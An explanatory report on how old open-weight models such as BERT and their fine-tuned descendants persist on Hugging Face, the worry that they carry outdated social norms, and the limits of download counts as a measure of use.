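# The persistence of old open-weight AI models and their fine-tuned descendants

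## Open-weight models, their descendants and the worry about ageing values

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can run by downloading its weights, the numbers set during training. Some models require users to accept a licence first. Companies, universities and hobbyists have released large numbers of these models since 2018, mostly through hubs, which are sites that store and distribute models. The main hub, Hugging Face, reported 13 million users and more than two million public models for 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Many of those models are modified versions of existing ones, uploaded under new names.

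Old models stay on Hugging Face after better ones arrive, and people and automated programs keep downloading them. Google researchers published the language model BERT in October 2018. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *BERT community* page still showed 41.8 million monthly downloads for the most popular version, bert-base-uncased. That model learned English from books and encyclopaedia articles written in 2018 or earlier. Ideas about families, jobs, gender and race have changed since then, as have the words people use for them. The worry is that the old models, and everything people have built from them, still carry the old assumptions.

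### Checkpoints, hubs and model cards

A neural network is stored as a long list of numbers, plus a description of how to combine them with an input. Developers train the network by showing it examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers to reduce those errors, many thousands of times. A checkpoint is a copy of the numbers saved at one moment. The model *bert-base-uncased* has 110 million of these numbers. At four bytes each, they take up 440 megabytes, the size of the main weights file in its Hugging Face repository.

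A checkpoint never changes by itself, because running a model only reads the weights. Millions of people can put sentences through BERT without changing it. A chatbot that knows this morning's news does so because its operator feeds the news into the input or has swapped in a newer checkpoint. Developers mostly like this stability. A company that has built its search engine around one checkpoint does not want the weights to change overnight, and a researcher who repeats an experiment needs the same file.

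People can replace the weights file, but a hub repository keeps its history, as code repositories do, so past versions stay available. For example, anyone could still open Hugging Face's *bert-base-uncased* at revision 1a7dd49. In a later snapshot, nobody had changed the main weights file for almost six years. Most changes to the repository in that time were to the description or added the weights in other file formats. A corrected file would reach only people who downloaded it after the replacement.

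Besides the weights, a repository holds a configuration file with the network's dimensions, a vocabulary (for BERT, about 30,000 words and word fragments) and often a model card. In the card, the publisher describes the model's purpose, training data, performance and flaws. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found cards for 67 per cent of them, with a median length of 238 words. BERT's makers wrote no card, so Hugging Face staff wrote one, *BERT base model (uncased)*. Some cards contain very little. The card for *bert-base-uncased*, a converted copy of the original by the developer ggerganov, has a tag with the parent's name and one line about the conversion.

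### Encoders and generative models

BERT is a text encoder, a model that turns text into numbers that other software can use, and it cannot chat. Its training hid 15 per cent of the words and word fragments in a passage and had the model predict them from the text on both sides. According to Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation, the model also had to predict whether one sentence followed another.

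To guess well, the network has to convert a sentence into lists of numbers that capture much of its meaning, and developers want those lists rather than the guesses. A search engine can encode a query and every document in its collection this way, then rank the documents by how close their numbers are to the query's. A classifier adds a small extra layer that turns the numbers into a label, such as "spam" or "not spam".

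A generative model produces text or images. A generative text model, such as a familiar chatbot, predicts the next word, appends it and repeats. Hugging Face's model card for BERT refers readers who want to generate text to GPT-2, an early generative model from OpenAI.

Much of the traffic to old models goes to encoders. Hugging Face describes models with hundreds of millions of weights as the ones that support search, tagging and document processing, and it puts the median size of a downloaded model in 2025 at 406 million weights. An outdated assumption may be harder to notice in an encoder than in a generative model, which can write the assumption out in a sentence that a user may notice and object to. In an encoder, the assumption is contained in the distances between lists of numbers and affects a rank or a score, so someone whose post is hidden by a filter never sees it stated.

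BERT's predictions for missing words show some of what it absorbed. When the Hugging Face team asked it to complete "The man worked as a", the most likely words were carpenter, waiter, barber, mechanic and salesman. For the woman, they were nurse, waitress, maid, prostitute and cook. Hugging Face's model card *BERT base model (cased)* covers a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters. Its list for the man includes lawyer, doctor and waiter, while its list for the woman is almost the same as before, with housekeeper in place of prostitute.

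### Four ways to make a descendant

A derivative, or descendant, is a model made from another model's weights. The other model is its base model, or parent. The root of a family is the first ancestor, which was not made from earlier weights. The running example here is the root bert-base-uncased and two generations of its descendants.

Fine-tuning means training the parent model further on new data. TextAttack, a project that builds tools for finding weaknesses in language software, published *bert-base-uncased-SST-2*, a fine-tune of BERT that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The new data came from SST-2, a standard collection of labelled sentences from film reviews. Developers usually add a new output layer to the encoder, and training then slightly changes all the parent's weights. The model's file list includes settings and test results from about 2020, and a bot later added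 the weights in a newer format. It has no model card. In June 2026 the model's page showed 60,068 downloads for the previous month and listed 18 demonstration apps that use it, including one that, judging by its title, scores the sentiment of patients' reports.

Quantization produces a copy of a model with its weights stored at lower precision, so that it takes less space and costs less to run. Going from 32 bits per weight to 8 rounds each weight to the nearest of 256 levels. Quantization reduced Intel's *bert-base-cased-finetuned-sst2-int8*, a relative of the TextAttack model, from 433 megabytes to 111 and lowered its test score from 0.9232 to 0.9151.

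The third generation of the running example is *bert-base-uncased-sst2-PTQ*, a quantized copy of TextAttack's classifier. Its Hugging Face page gives its accuracy as 91.74 per cent, down from 92.43 before quantization, or six more mistakes on a test of 872 sentences. The uploader left the fields for description, intended uses and limitations at "More information needed".

That copy had two downloads in a month, so it matters little. Others have spread further. Intel's *INT8 DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2* (2022) is a compressed version of a sentiment classifier descended from DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. The internet company Cloudflare offers the same classifier to its customers as *distilbert-sst-2-int8*, at $0.026 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words).

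An adapter is a small file of added weights that changes how a base model behaves when a program loads the two together. The base model's own weights stay the same. In the most common design, the adapter stores its correction to a block of weights as two thinner blocks. For example, a correction to a block of 768 by 768 weights (589,824 numbers) can be stored as blocks of 768 by 8 and 8 by 768 (12,288 numbers in total).

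A merge combines the weights of two or more models without new training. The simplest method averages the corresponding weights of models with the same architecture.

A model's lineage is the chain of derivations that leads to it from its root. In the running example, the chain goes from bert-base-uncased to the film-review classifier to the compressed copy. Laufer and colleagues draw such chains as family trees, with each fine-tune, adapter or quantization as a branch. A merge doesn't fit neatly into a tree because it has more than one parent. One of their trees starts from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and holds 146 derivatives over five generations. Of Granite's eighteen direct offspring, five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantizations, and only two of the fine-tunes had offspring of their own. Families differ in size and make-up. Hugging Face's *bert-base-chinese* page lists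 284 fine-tunes, three adapters and three quantizations, while the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba have more than 113,000 derivatives by Hugging Face's count.

### The argument

The worry about ageing values has four premises.

1. Old models stay in use.
2. Their descendants keep their normative defaults, meaning the value-laden judgements, categories and assumptions that a model applies when nobody tells it otherwise.
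3. Nobody corrects those defaults, in the old models or in the descendants.
4. Norms have moved since the old models' makers trained them.

The conclusion is that software goes on applying outdated norms, and that the outdated norms may accumulate.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding by Hutchinson and colleagues that BERT associates phrases about people with disabilities with more negative words. In the running example, TextAttack trained BERT on film reviews, which presumably did little to change that association. The resulting classifier has no model card to warn users. If the association survived the fine-tuning, an app that uses the classifier to score patients' reports could rate some of them as more negative than they are because they mention a wheelchair. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it could happen without anyone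 departing from ordinary practice on the hub.

Without the second premise, the worry would cover only people who run a 2018 file directly, and a developer could escape it by fine-tuning. The Hugging Face team put the premise most bluntly on BERT's own card, where they followed the lists of jobs with the sentence "This bias will also affect all fine-tuned versions of this model." The claim covers every descendant, past and future, but the card offers no experiment to support it. *Bias and limitations*, a lesson in Hugging Face's online course, also uses BERT as its example and gives a milder caution to anyone who plans to put a pretrained or fine-tuned model into a product.

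The four premises do not establish the last part of the conclusion, about accumulation. All four could hold while the number of stale models stayed constant from year to year. Accumulation would also require people to make stale descendants faster than they retire them, or old models to pass their assumptions on to new ones.

### Where the worry comes from

In March 2021, Bender and colleagues named this problem "value-lock". They reasoned that social movements work partly by changing language. A movement coins terms, attacks accepted accounts of events and wins some people over to new ones. Software built on a language model risks preserving the older, less inclusive accounts.

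"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" illustrates the worry about ageing values with Wikipedia, one of the two sources of BERT's training text. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's coverage of shootings of Black people increased and articles about new cases appeared sooner. Editors also wrote or revised articles on earlier cases. A model trained on Wikipedia before those changes would not reflect them.

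Bender and colleagues doubted that retraining would keep up, because they thought the computing cost alone would probably stop even large corporations from fully retraining big models often enough. They allowed that fine-tuning might help, but only if someone finds text that uses the new framing and can test whether the model has learned it. New text, like old text, will omit or distort a movement that the press ignores or covers only when it turns violent.

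Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (December 2021) discussed the same problem under the name "value lock-in" in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a catalogue of 21 risks by researchers mostly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They argued that a model must be continually updated with newer and broader data unless it is meant to represent one particular community and period. Their examples are changes in English usage. English speakers used to call an unspecified doctor or lawyer "he" and now also use "she" or "they". The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made the singular "they" its word of the year in 2019, a year after BERT came out. "Queer" was widely a slur before the people it targeted reclaimed it.

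Lazaridou and colleagues found that language models do worse on text from outside the period of their training data. Making the models bigger did not fix this, but training them on newer text helped. Because the study measured how well models predict words rather than what values they express, it only makes it plausible that their values become outdated too.

Weidinger and colleagues added a stronger claim, that lock-in could hold society back. If widely used software keeps treating a word as an insult, the word is harder to reclaim.

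Both papers are chiefly about very large models and what their makers should do. The largest model available to people outside a laboratory at the time was GPT-3, which OpenAI ran on its own servers, so OpenAI could have moved every user to a newer model by replacing it there. Developers of open-weight models cannot replace the copies that others have downloaded. Bender and colleagues mentioned compressed versions of BERT in a passage about model size, but did not connect them with value-lock. Other sources, including BERT's model card, made the further point that when a model is out of date, so are its thousands of descendants.

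The catalogue of risks contains an earlier version of the accumulation idea. Weidinger and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, describe a loop in which a model repeats a norm, people pick up the phrasing, their writing goes into the next training set, and the next model repeats the norm more readily. They present this as a possibility and offer no measurements of it. The loop fits generative models much better than encoders, because an encoder that ranks search results produces no text for a later model to train on.

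## What a download count measures

The first premise, that old models stay in use, rests mostly on download counts, such as the 41.8 million a month for bert-base-uncased. Hugging Face produces these counts by adding up requests to its servers for certain small files, so they don't measure how many people use a model or how many copies exist. A request can come from a researcher, a company's search engine or a test script that loads the model and discards it a second later.

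### How the hub counts

The weights of a large model may fill dozens of files. If the hub counted every file, one person fetching one model could register as fifty downloads. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub therefore counts only requests for designated "query files".

1. A program asks the hub for a file over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. A GET request asks for the file itself. A HEAD request asks only for details such as the file's size and version.
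2. The hub's server checks whether the file is a query file for that repository. The usual one is the configuration file, config.json.
3. If it is, the server adds one download, for a HEAD request as well as for a GET.

The developers of a software library can replace the default counting rule with their own. For Nvidia's NeMo toolkit, the hub counts every file whose name ends in .nemo. It also counts every .gguf file. GGUF is a format that packs a whole model into one file, often for use on a personal computer, so someone who copies an entire repository with ten quantized versions adds ten downloads, though most people take only one version. For image generators that work with Hugging Face's Diffusers library, the hub counts model_index.json and any weights file at the top level of the repository, because users of some image programs download those weights files by hand.

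For BERT and most other text models, a download is a request for config.json. In Hugging Face's *opt-125m* repository, which contains a small language model and takes up 506 megabytes, that file is 705 bytes. A program can add a download by fetching the file or by requesting only its version number.

Repeated requests for a model can each count as a download, so a program that loads BERT a thousand times in an hour can add a thousand downloads. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* warns publishers that download figures "are not deduplicated by user". For datasets, Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* says that the hub counts everything one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download, but the hub has no such rule for models.

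A model's page shows its downloads over the past thirty days, and programmers can also request an all-time total from the hub. In June 2026 a user who had been recording the all-time totals reported on Hugging Face's forum, in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, that some had fallen, although a cumulative count should only rise. The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a recent language model from China, had dropped from 6.69 million to 6.00 million in five days. A Hugging Face employee replied that this was a known issue. Outsiders can't tell whether the company had removed automated traffic from the totals or its counter was faulty.

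### Requests without use

Programmers test their software automatically, often after every change. A test that needs a language model loads a small one to check that the code runs. Hugging Face has published models only for this purpose, including *tiny-random-OPTForCausalLM*, whose weights are random numbers. It can't do any task, but its page has shown 316,506 downloads for a single month, or about seven a minute.

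Cloud computing adds more downloads. Hugging Face's Python software saves a copy of each model it fetches, so a laptop can load the model from disk the next time. A rented cloud machine often starts with an empty disk and has to fetch the model again. Even when a copy exists, the software normally checks the hub for a newer version by sending a HEAD request, which can count as a download.

### Use without requests

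Operators can switch that check off. The forum thread *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment* gives instructions for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers. The operator copies the model to a local folder, points vLLM to it, and changes one setting to stop vLLM from trying to go online. The server can then run the model for years without adding to the download count.

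Downloads that don't request a query file aren't counted. In another thread, *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, an uploader complained that the count didn't rise when people downloaded his model by direct link or through Hugging Face's own Python library. He eventually added a dummy config.yaml file, and downloads of that file were counted.

Hugging Face's download counts do not include downloads from other hubs, which keep their own counts. Hugging Face is not accessible in China, where developers can use ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba. *OPT-6.7B NPU 适配验证*, a developer's notes on GitCode about running a 2022 language model on Huawei's Ascend chips, begins with a download from ModelScope.

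The largest gap is probably between downloading a model and serving it. The newsletter writer Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that someone may download a model and never run it, or download it once and use it to answer billions of requests. Cloudflare, for example, can offer its compressed sentiment classifier to every customer from a handful of copies.

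Small old models are convenient for tests, which inflates their download counts, but they are also easy to build into products, which hides their use. These errors don't cancel out, and the balance between them will differ from model to model.

### 45 billion requests, 2 billion downloads

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, made the most thorough attempt to clean the figures. They had access to Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, and they took two steps. First, they counted at most one download of a model per user per day. Then they dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models and, by the paper's abstract, 2.2 billion downloads. (The introduction gives 1.7 billion.)

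The second step removed more than half the models but only 2.4 per cent of the downloads. The removed models include obscure derivatives such as the quantized copy of TextAttack's classifier, which had two downloads in a month. Such models hardly matter to a study of how much people use stale models, but a study of how many stale models exist would need to keep them.

The first step made a much bigger difference. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, a community article on Hugging Face (2025), put the raw all-time total at 45,438,836,957 on 1 October 2025, about twenty times the deduplicated figure. Similarly, in Friedman's snapshot of July 2026, the 3,000 most downloaded models had 2.81 billion raw downloads in thirty days, more than Longpre and colleagues found for the whole hub in five years.

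The two totals differ mainly because they count different things. If an engineer restarts a server twenty times in a day, the raw count rises by twenty and the deduplicated count by one, but both reflect the same real use. The gap therefore doesn't mean that nineteen out of twenty downloads are fake. The totals also end a month or two apart and cover different sets of models, but these differences explain only a small part of the gap.

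Deduplication also depends on what counts as a user. In the detailed logs that Hugging Face sells to publishers, a logged-in user appears as a scrambled account number and anyone else as a scrambled internet address. If Longpre and colleagues identified users the same way, a university whose staff share one address would count as a single user, while a cloud service that gets a new address for every machine would count as many. The twenty-to-one ratio is also an average over the whole hub, and the ratio for BERT could be five to one or a hundred to one.

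### Are the old downloads automated?

Longpre and colleagues accept that even their cleaned figures are "at best proxies" for use. They also write that raw counts show a disproportionate number of downloads for models from before 2023, which they attribute to outdated software that keeps loading those models automatically "without any meaningful usage". If they are right, the first premise loses most of its support.

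As an example, Longpre and colleagues report that vLLM's automatic tests download OPT-125M, although hardly anyone uses it for real work. OPT-125M is the smallest in a family of language models that Meta released in 2022, with sizes from 125 million to 175 billion weights according to Hugging Face's *OPT*.

The example is plausible. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) gives an insider's account of the testing system. vLLM's developers accepted 1,918 changes to the program in June 2026. They run the tests hundreds of times a day, and each run can involve hundreds of jobs. When a job runs on hardware the project rents by the hour, it gets a fresh machine, which shuts down when the job ends.

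Two hundred runs a day, with two hundred jobs each, make roughly 40,000 jobs a day. If each job requested OPT-125M's config.json once, this project alone would add about 1.2 million downloads a month to the model's count. The true figure is probably lower, since many jobs will load another model or none. Luu also reports that the project now downloads weights once per cluster of machines and lets the jobs read them from shared storage. This saves bandwidth but may not reduce the download count by as much, because a job that reads a shared copy may still check with the hub that it is current.

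So automatic tests can give a little-used model a large count, but that is not enough to support a claim about pre-2023 models in general. Even at 1.2 million downloads a month each, about 35 projects of vLLM's size would have to load BERT in every job to produce BERT's 41.8 million. Thousands of smaller projects might together produce that many, since BERT is a common example in tutorials and test code, but Longpre and colleagues offer no evidence that they do.

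Their wording also conflates being automatic with being useless. Almost all software on a server loads its models automatically. Programmers also test with recent models as well as old ones. Every night, vLLM's developers check speed and accuracy on a suite of recent models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.5.

### The Rolling Window Filter

To reduce suspected automatic traffic, Longpre and colleagues count a download only if it happens within a year of the model's creation, a rule they call the Rolling Window Filter. For a model that appeared on 1 March 2021, downloads count until 1 March 2022. They reason that a better or more efficient version usually comes out well within a year, after which automatic downloads increasingly outnumber those that reflect a choice.

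The filter suits their main question, which is how developers and countries gain and lose ground, because early downloads of a new model are a fair sign of what people are currently choosing. But it excludes every download of a model more than a year old, so it can't show whether anyone still uses old models. A model from 2021 would have a filtered count of zero for 2025 whether every hospital in Europe ran it or nobody did. A filtered ranking is therefore not evidence that old models have faded.

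The filter also lets some old models through because it relies on creation dates, which are unreliable. Hugging Face began storing these dates on 2 March 2022, and its Python library's documentation gives that day as the earliest possible value. A table of models on Hugging Face includes some that nobody has modified since 2020 but none with a creation date before March 2022. A filter that uses the stored date would treat BERT as a new model until March 2023. This is the most likely reason bert-base-uncased accounts for 2.9 per cent of all-time downloads in the filtered ranking. The hub has carried BERT since 2019 and the download records start in June 2020, so a filter using the real date should have removed nearly all of its downloads.

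New copies of old weights also pass the filter. Among the models supposedly created between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues list stable-diffusion-v1-5, a 2022 image generator that somebody had uploaded again, with 2.4 per cent of downloads. The same list has a converted copy of CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021 to match images with text. Around late 2025, a Hugging Face employee uploaded a new copy of OPT-125M to an account for internal testing. The filter would count a year of downloads from that copy, although Longpre and colleagues wanted to exclude test traffic for old models.

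### A search service with a model from 2021

Suppose a company runs a search engine for legal documents using an embedding model from 2021, an encoder made for comparing texts. Each of the company's twenty servers shuts down and restarts ten times a day as traffic rises and falls, and requests config.json from the hub at every start. Customers make a million searches a day. The possible measures for a thirty-day month are as follows.

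| Measure | Result for the month |
|---|---|
| Raw downloads | 6,000 |
| Deduplicated downloads, if all servers log in with one account | 30 |
| Deduplicated downloads, if they don't log in and have twenty fixed addresses | 600 |
| Downloads after the Rolling Window Filter | 0 |
| Services that depend on the model | 1 |
| Searches that use the model | 30 million |

Customers rely on the model for every search, even though its downloads are automatic and repetitive and largely fit the description of idle traffic. If an engineer moved the model to a local folder and switched off the online check, every download figure in the table would fall to zero, and the customers wouldn't notice.

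A test job can send exactly the same request for config.json, run one dummy sentence through the model and quit, so very different kinds of use can produce the same count. The most downloaded model in Friedman's snapshot was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an embedding model from 2021, with 255.4 million raw downloads in thirty days. About 42,600 companies like the one above would account for all of them, as would about 210 test systems on the scale of the vLLM estimate, with no customers. The real mixture must lie somewhere in between, but it can't be determined from the total.

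### Evidence that would separate idle requests from use

Request-level logs would help most. Hugging Face exports them to organisations on its most expensive plan. For each request, they list the time, the type of request, the server's response, the country, a scrambled account or address, and the user agent, which is the text a program uses to identify itself. An analyst could set aside HEAD requests, look for bursts that follow changes to a program's code, and pick out user agents that belong to testing services. The legal search engine would show up as the same account or addresses returning month after month. But the logs don't record what a program did with the model after the file was sent, and a test on a rented machine may look the same as a server starting up.

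Publishers can buy logs only for their own models, so Google could examine BERT's traffic but an outside researcher could not. Hugging Face is better placed to examine such traffic. *Economies of Open Intelligence* drew on the company's internal databases, and four of its nine authors work there. A breakdown of pre-2023 downloads by request type and user agent would test the paper's claim about automatic software far better than the vLLM example does.

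Dependency data, meaning records of which programs rely on which models, are easier for outsiders to get. A researcher could search public code for a model's name and separate test folders from working applications. The hub's own pages provide a cruder measure by listing the demonstration apps that use each model. The random-weight test model has about five times the monthly downloads of TextAttack's sentiment classifier (316,506 against 60,068), but its page lists one app, while the classifier's lists eighteen. Two models are too few to prove much, and a listed app may have had no visitors for years, but the difference is what one would expect if app listings reflect practical use better than downloads do. The serious weakness of dependency data is that most commercial code is private.

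Surveys could cover private systems, including servers that never contact the hub. A researcher would ask companies which models their products load, what each model does and when somebody last replaced it. The answers would be limited by what respondents know, and a company that bought its spam filter or search tool from a supplier may not know that the product contains a 2021 encoder.

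## How long old models stay in circulation

Someone who claims that old models persist could mean any of three things.

- **Absolute downloads:** people and programs still fetch the model many times a month.
- **Share:** the model still accounts for a large part of all downloads.
- **Half-life:** the model's monthly downloads take a long time to fall to half their peak.

The three measures can give different results. Suppose a model had 10 million of the hub's 100 million monthly downloads in 2022 and has 20 million of its 2 billion now. Its downloads have doubled, but its share has dropped from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. It has no half-life yet, because its downloads haven't started to fall.

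Absolute downloads matter most for the worry about ageing values, because a stale spam filter does the same harm however many other models people download that month. Share of downloads is a better guide to which model a developer starting a project today is likely to choose, and half-life better indicates how long the problem would last if nobody acted.

### The most downloaded models of 2026

Hugging Face published an analysis of its hub's traffic in August 2026. According to The AI Wire's short summary, *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), none of the 25 most downloaded models came out in 2026, and thirteen date from 2022. The ranking covers downloads during 2026, as theCUBE Research notes, so downloads from earlier years don't explain the old models' places in it.

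The 2026 models had less time to collect downloads, and one released in July had almost no time. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because a new model can collect a very large number within months. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that reads text and images, in October 2025. By 23 May 2026 it had 206.8 million downloads, or nearly 30 million a month, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people adopt open language models. Friedman's snapshot of July 2026 gives a rough idea of the competition. The ten most downloaded models took 24.8 per cent of the downloads in his sample and the top hundred took 53.4 per cent, so the average model between eleventh and hundredth place had about 9 million a month. A model released in January or February 2026 that was as popular as Qwen3-VL-2B would have had a good chance of making the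 list.

The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, from 2021, ranks first with 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Alibaba claims a little over 3 billion downloads in six months for its more than 460 Qwen models combined, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* (2026). The five-year-old model therefore had about half as many downloads as the most popular family of current models.

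Its downloads are also rising. Cloudsmith's *top 10 most popular llm models on hugging face* (2026) lists 142 million for January 2026, and Friedman's July snapshot lists 255.4 million, an increase of 80 per cent in six months. These are raw counts, so a few very busy automated systems could account for much of the growth. Still, the counts show no decline from which to calculate a half-life.

Few people seem to notice that old models are still in use. The AI Wire reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 5,156 likes, Hugging Face's equivalent of bookmarks, and that only one model appears in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes. Likes mostly arrive in the weeks after a big release.

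### How old are the models from 2022?

The figure of thirteen models from 2022 looks oddly high. That wasn't an especially good year for the kinds of model that get the most downloads, and BERT, RoBERTa and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 are all older. The likely explanation is that the hub's stored creation dates start on 2 March 2022, so a chart of models by year of creation puts everything from 2018 to 2021 in the 2022 column.

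Some of the best-known candidates for the list can be checked one at a time.

| Model | Made for | First release | Creation year on the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| bert-base-uncased | encoding English text | 2018 | 2022 |
| roberta-base | encoding English text | 2019 | 2022 |
| clip-vit-base-patch32 | matching images with text | 2021 | 2022 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | comparing sentences | 2021 | 2022 |
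| ast-finetuned-audioset-10-10-0.4593 | labelling sounds | 2021 | 2022 |

Researchers at MIT published the last of these models, a sound classifier, in 2021, but it reached Hugging Face only in November 2022. The date stored there is the actual upload date, but it is a year later than the weights' publication. By October 2025 the classifier was the second most downloaded model on the hub, according to a Hugging Face community article that counted downloads for the 50 leading publishers.

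The five may not all be among the thirteen, but all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is certainly in the top 25, and bert-base-uncased, with 41.8 million downloads a month, almost certainly is too. "From 2022" therefore means "from 2022 or earlier". The hub can make an old model look newer but never older, so correcting the error strengthens the case that old models persist. The correction also matters for the argument about norms, because a model trained on text from 2018 has missed four more years of change than one trained in 2022.

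### Google and Meta

The same community article breaks down all-time downloads by publisher, as of 1 October 2025. For Google, 64 per cent went to BERT, 6.8 per cent to T5 and 3.2 per cent to ALBERT, all released between 2018 and 2020. The remaining 26 per cent covers everything else Google has published, including the newer Gemma models, which it promotes far more. For Meta, 48.3 per cent went to RoBERTa, a 2019 refinement of BERT, and 9 per cent to the much more famous Llama models. For OpenAI, 28 per cent went to the account that holds GPT-2, its text generator from 2019.

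All-time totals favour old models, which have had longer to collect downloads. For Meta's models, monthly averages roughly correct for this. The download records that Longpre and colleagues used start in June 2020, so they cover about 64 months for RoBERTa and about 27 for Llama, which has been on the hub since July 2023. Averaged over those periods, RoBERTa gained 0.75 per cent of Meta's all-time total per month and Llama 0.33 per cent. This reduces RoBERTa's lead from more than five to one to a little over two to one. The true ratio for 2025 could be lower still, because the whole hub has grown and downloads were not spread evenly over time. The totals are good evidence that the old encoders have been very heavily downloaded, but they are weaker evidence of how heavily in any particular month.

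More recent figures by publisher are hard to interpret. Business Standard, citing Hugging Face's August report, gives Google 418 million downloads for 2026 and Meta 227 million. At its June rate, bert-base-uncased alone would have had about 290 million downloads in seven months, or 70 per cent of Google's figure. Llama was gaining about 25 million a month over the winter, which would make up some 175 million of Meta's total and leave very little for RoBERTa. The count probably covers only some of each company's accounts, since Google and Meta keep their old encoders on separate ones (google-bert and FacebookAI), though RoBERTa's downloads may have collapsed instead. If the count is partial, the news that Qwen has overtaken Google and Meta is based on a comparison that omits much of what people download from them.

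Trends are similarly hard to establish. In the October 2025 count, models with fewer than a billion weights took 92.5 per cent of the downloads for which the size was known. The AI Wire gives 83 per cent for August 2026. The earlier figure covers only the 50 leading publishers and the later one the whole hub, so the difference doesn't establish that small models, including the old encoders, are losing ground. The hub's totals may also have been recounted in between. In spring 2026 Hugging Face reported that about half of its more than two million models had fewer than 200 downloads, which leaves roughly a million with more. In August the share below 200 was 85.6 per cent of 2.96 million, which leaves about 430,000. A model's lifetime downloads can't fall, so unless people deleted half a million moderately popular models, the two reports must be based on different counting methods.

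As of October 2025, text encoders accounted for more than 45 per cent of the top 50 publishers' all-time downloads, compared with 9.5 per cent for the generative models behind most chatbots. Base encoders such as BERT made up 22.3 per cent of the total, and models fine-tuned from them made up 22.7 per cent. If fine-tuned models inherit their base models' defaults, counting only the base models would miss about half of the encoder downloads that carry those defaults.

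### Generative models turn over faster

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 generative language models released since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They leave out embedding models and image generators, so their figures don't cover BERT. Llama is their best case for studying decline because it used to be the leading family.

Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and was down to 11 per cent by February 2026. Its fall on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models on many companies' servers, was faster. There Meta's models handled 37.4 per cent of the text in January 2025 and none by August. (The zero is not quite literal. OpenRouter supplied data only for the ten most used open models each month, so it means that no Llama model made the top ten.)

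Llama's monthly downloads, by contrast, stayed flat or fell gently between March 2025 and March 2026, and did not halve. Its cumulative total rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476.0 million in March 2026, or about 25 million a month. For the half-year before that, Lambert and Brand's regional totals give a lower limit. All American models together had 177 million downloads in March 2025, so Llama had at most that many and must have gained at least 147 million by September, which is again about 25 million a month or somewhat more. However, Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from the later data, which could hide part of a decline.

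Over the same winter, Qwen gained about 103 million downloads a month. Llama lost share mainly because other developers' models gained downloads, not because its own users left. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* adds that Llama was still by far the most downloaded Western family in late 2025, although Meta was no longer updating or supporting it.

The difference between OpenRouter and the hub probably reflects how much work it takes to switch models. A developer using OpenRouter can switch by changing one name in a program, but a company that has fine-tuned Llama on its own documents would have to repeat the training and testing. OpenRouter's customers also tend to be developers looking for the best current model at a good price, so their habits are a poor guide to what a hospital or bank does with a system it set up two years ago.

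Individual models give some idea of a half-life. DeepSeek OCR, which reads text from images, had one of the strongest launches among small models in late 2025. Lambert and Brand give its cumulative downloads at intervals after release, and subtracting each from the next gives the monthly rate:

| Days after release | Cumulative downloads | Downloads per 30 days in the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.3 million | 4.3 million |
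| 60 | 9.4 million | 5.1 million |
| 90 | 12.8 million | 3.4 million |
| 180 | 21.4 million | 2.9 million |

The rate peaked in the second month. It averaged 56 per cent of the peak over months four to six, so the half-life was probably not much more than six months if the decline continued. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gets 21.4 million downloads in about two and a half days.

Other models behave quite differently. To compare them, Lambert and Brand use a Relative Adoption Metric, which divides a model's downloads at a given age by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. The small model Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, compared with 500,000 for the tenth-ranked model in its class at that age, so it scored 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. MiniMax M2.1, from a Chinese company, dropped from 4.2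 after a week to 0.8 after 90 days. The metric helps separate lasting adoption from brief interest, but it covers only a model's first year, and most of the ageing relevant to this report happens later.

Lambert and Brand's lists of the most downloaded models by size, from May 2026, suggest that bigger models are replaced faster. Among models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from July 2024 leads with 152.4 million downloads, and eight of the top ten date from 2024 or earlier. Llama-2-7b, from July 2023, is still ninth. Among models with more than 250 billion weights, three of the top ten came out in 2026. Their ranking is more striking because the totals are cumulative, and newer models have had less time to accumulate downloads. Running a model of this size takes a cluster of expensive processors, and the few organisations that have one presumably replace a model quickly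 when a better one appears.

People who run generative models on their own computers often use compressed copies rather than the originals. In October 2025, copies by individual uploaders accounted for 15.6 per cent of downloads of models above a billion weights. One uploader, TheBloke, accounted for 4.5 per cent although he had published nothing since 2024, and his most popular file was a compressed copy of phi-2, a Microsoft model from 2023. People keep downloading old versions here too, but many new models are being added in GGUF, the main format for local use. According to The AI Wire, the number of repositories that use GGUF rose by 464 per cent in seven months of 2026.

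### A growth curve for fine-tunes

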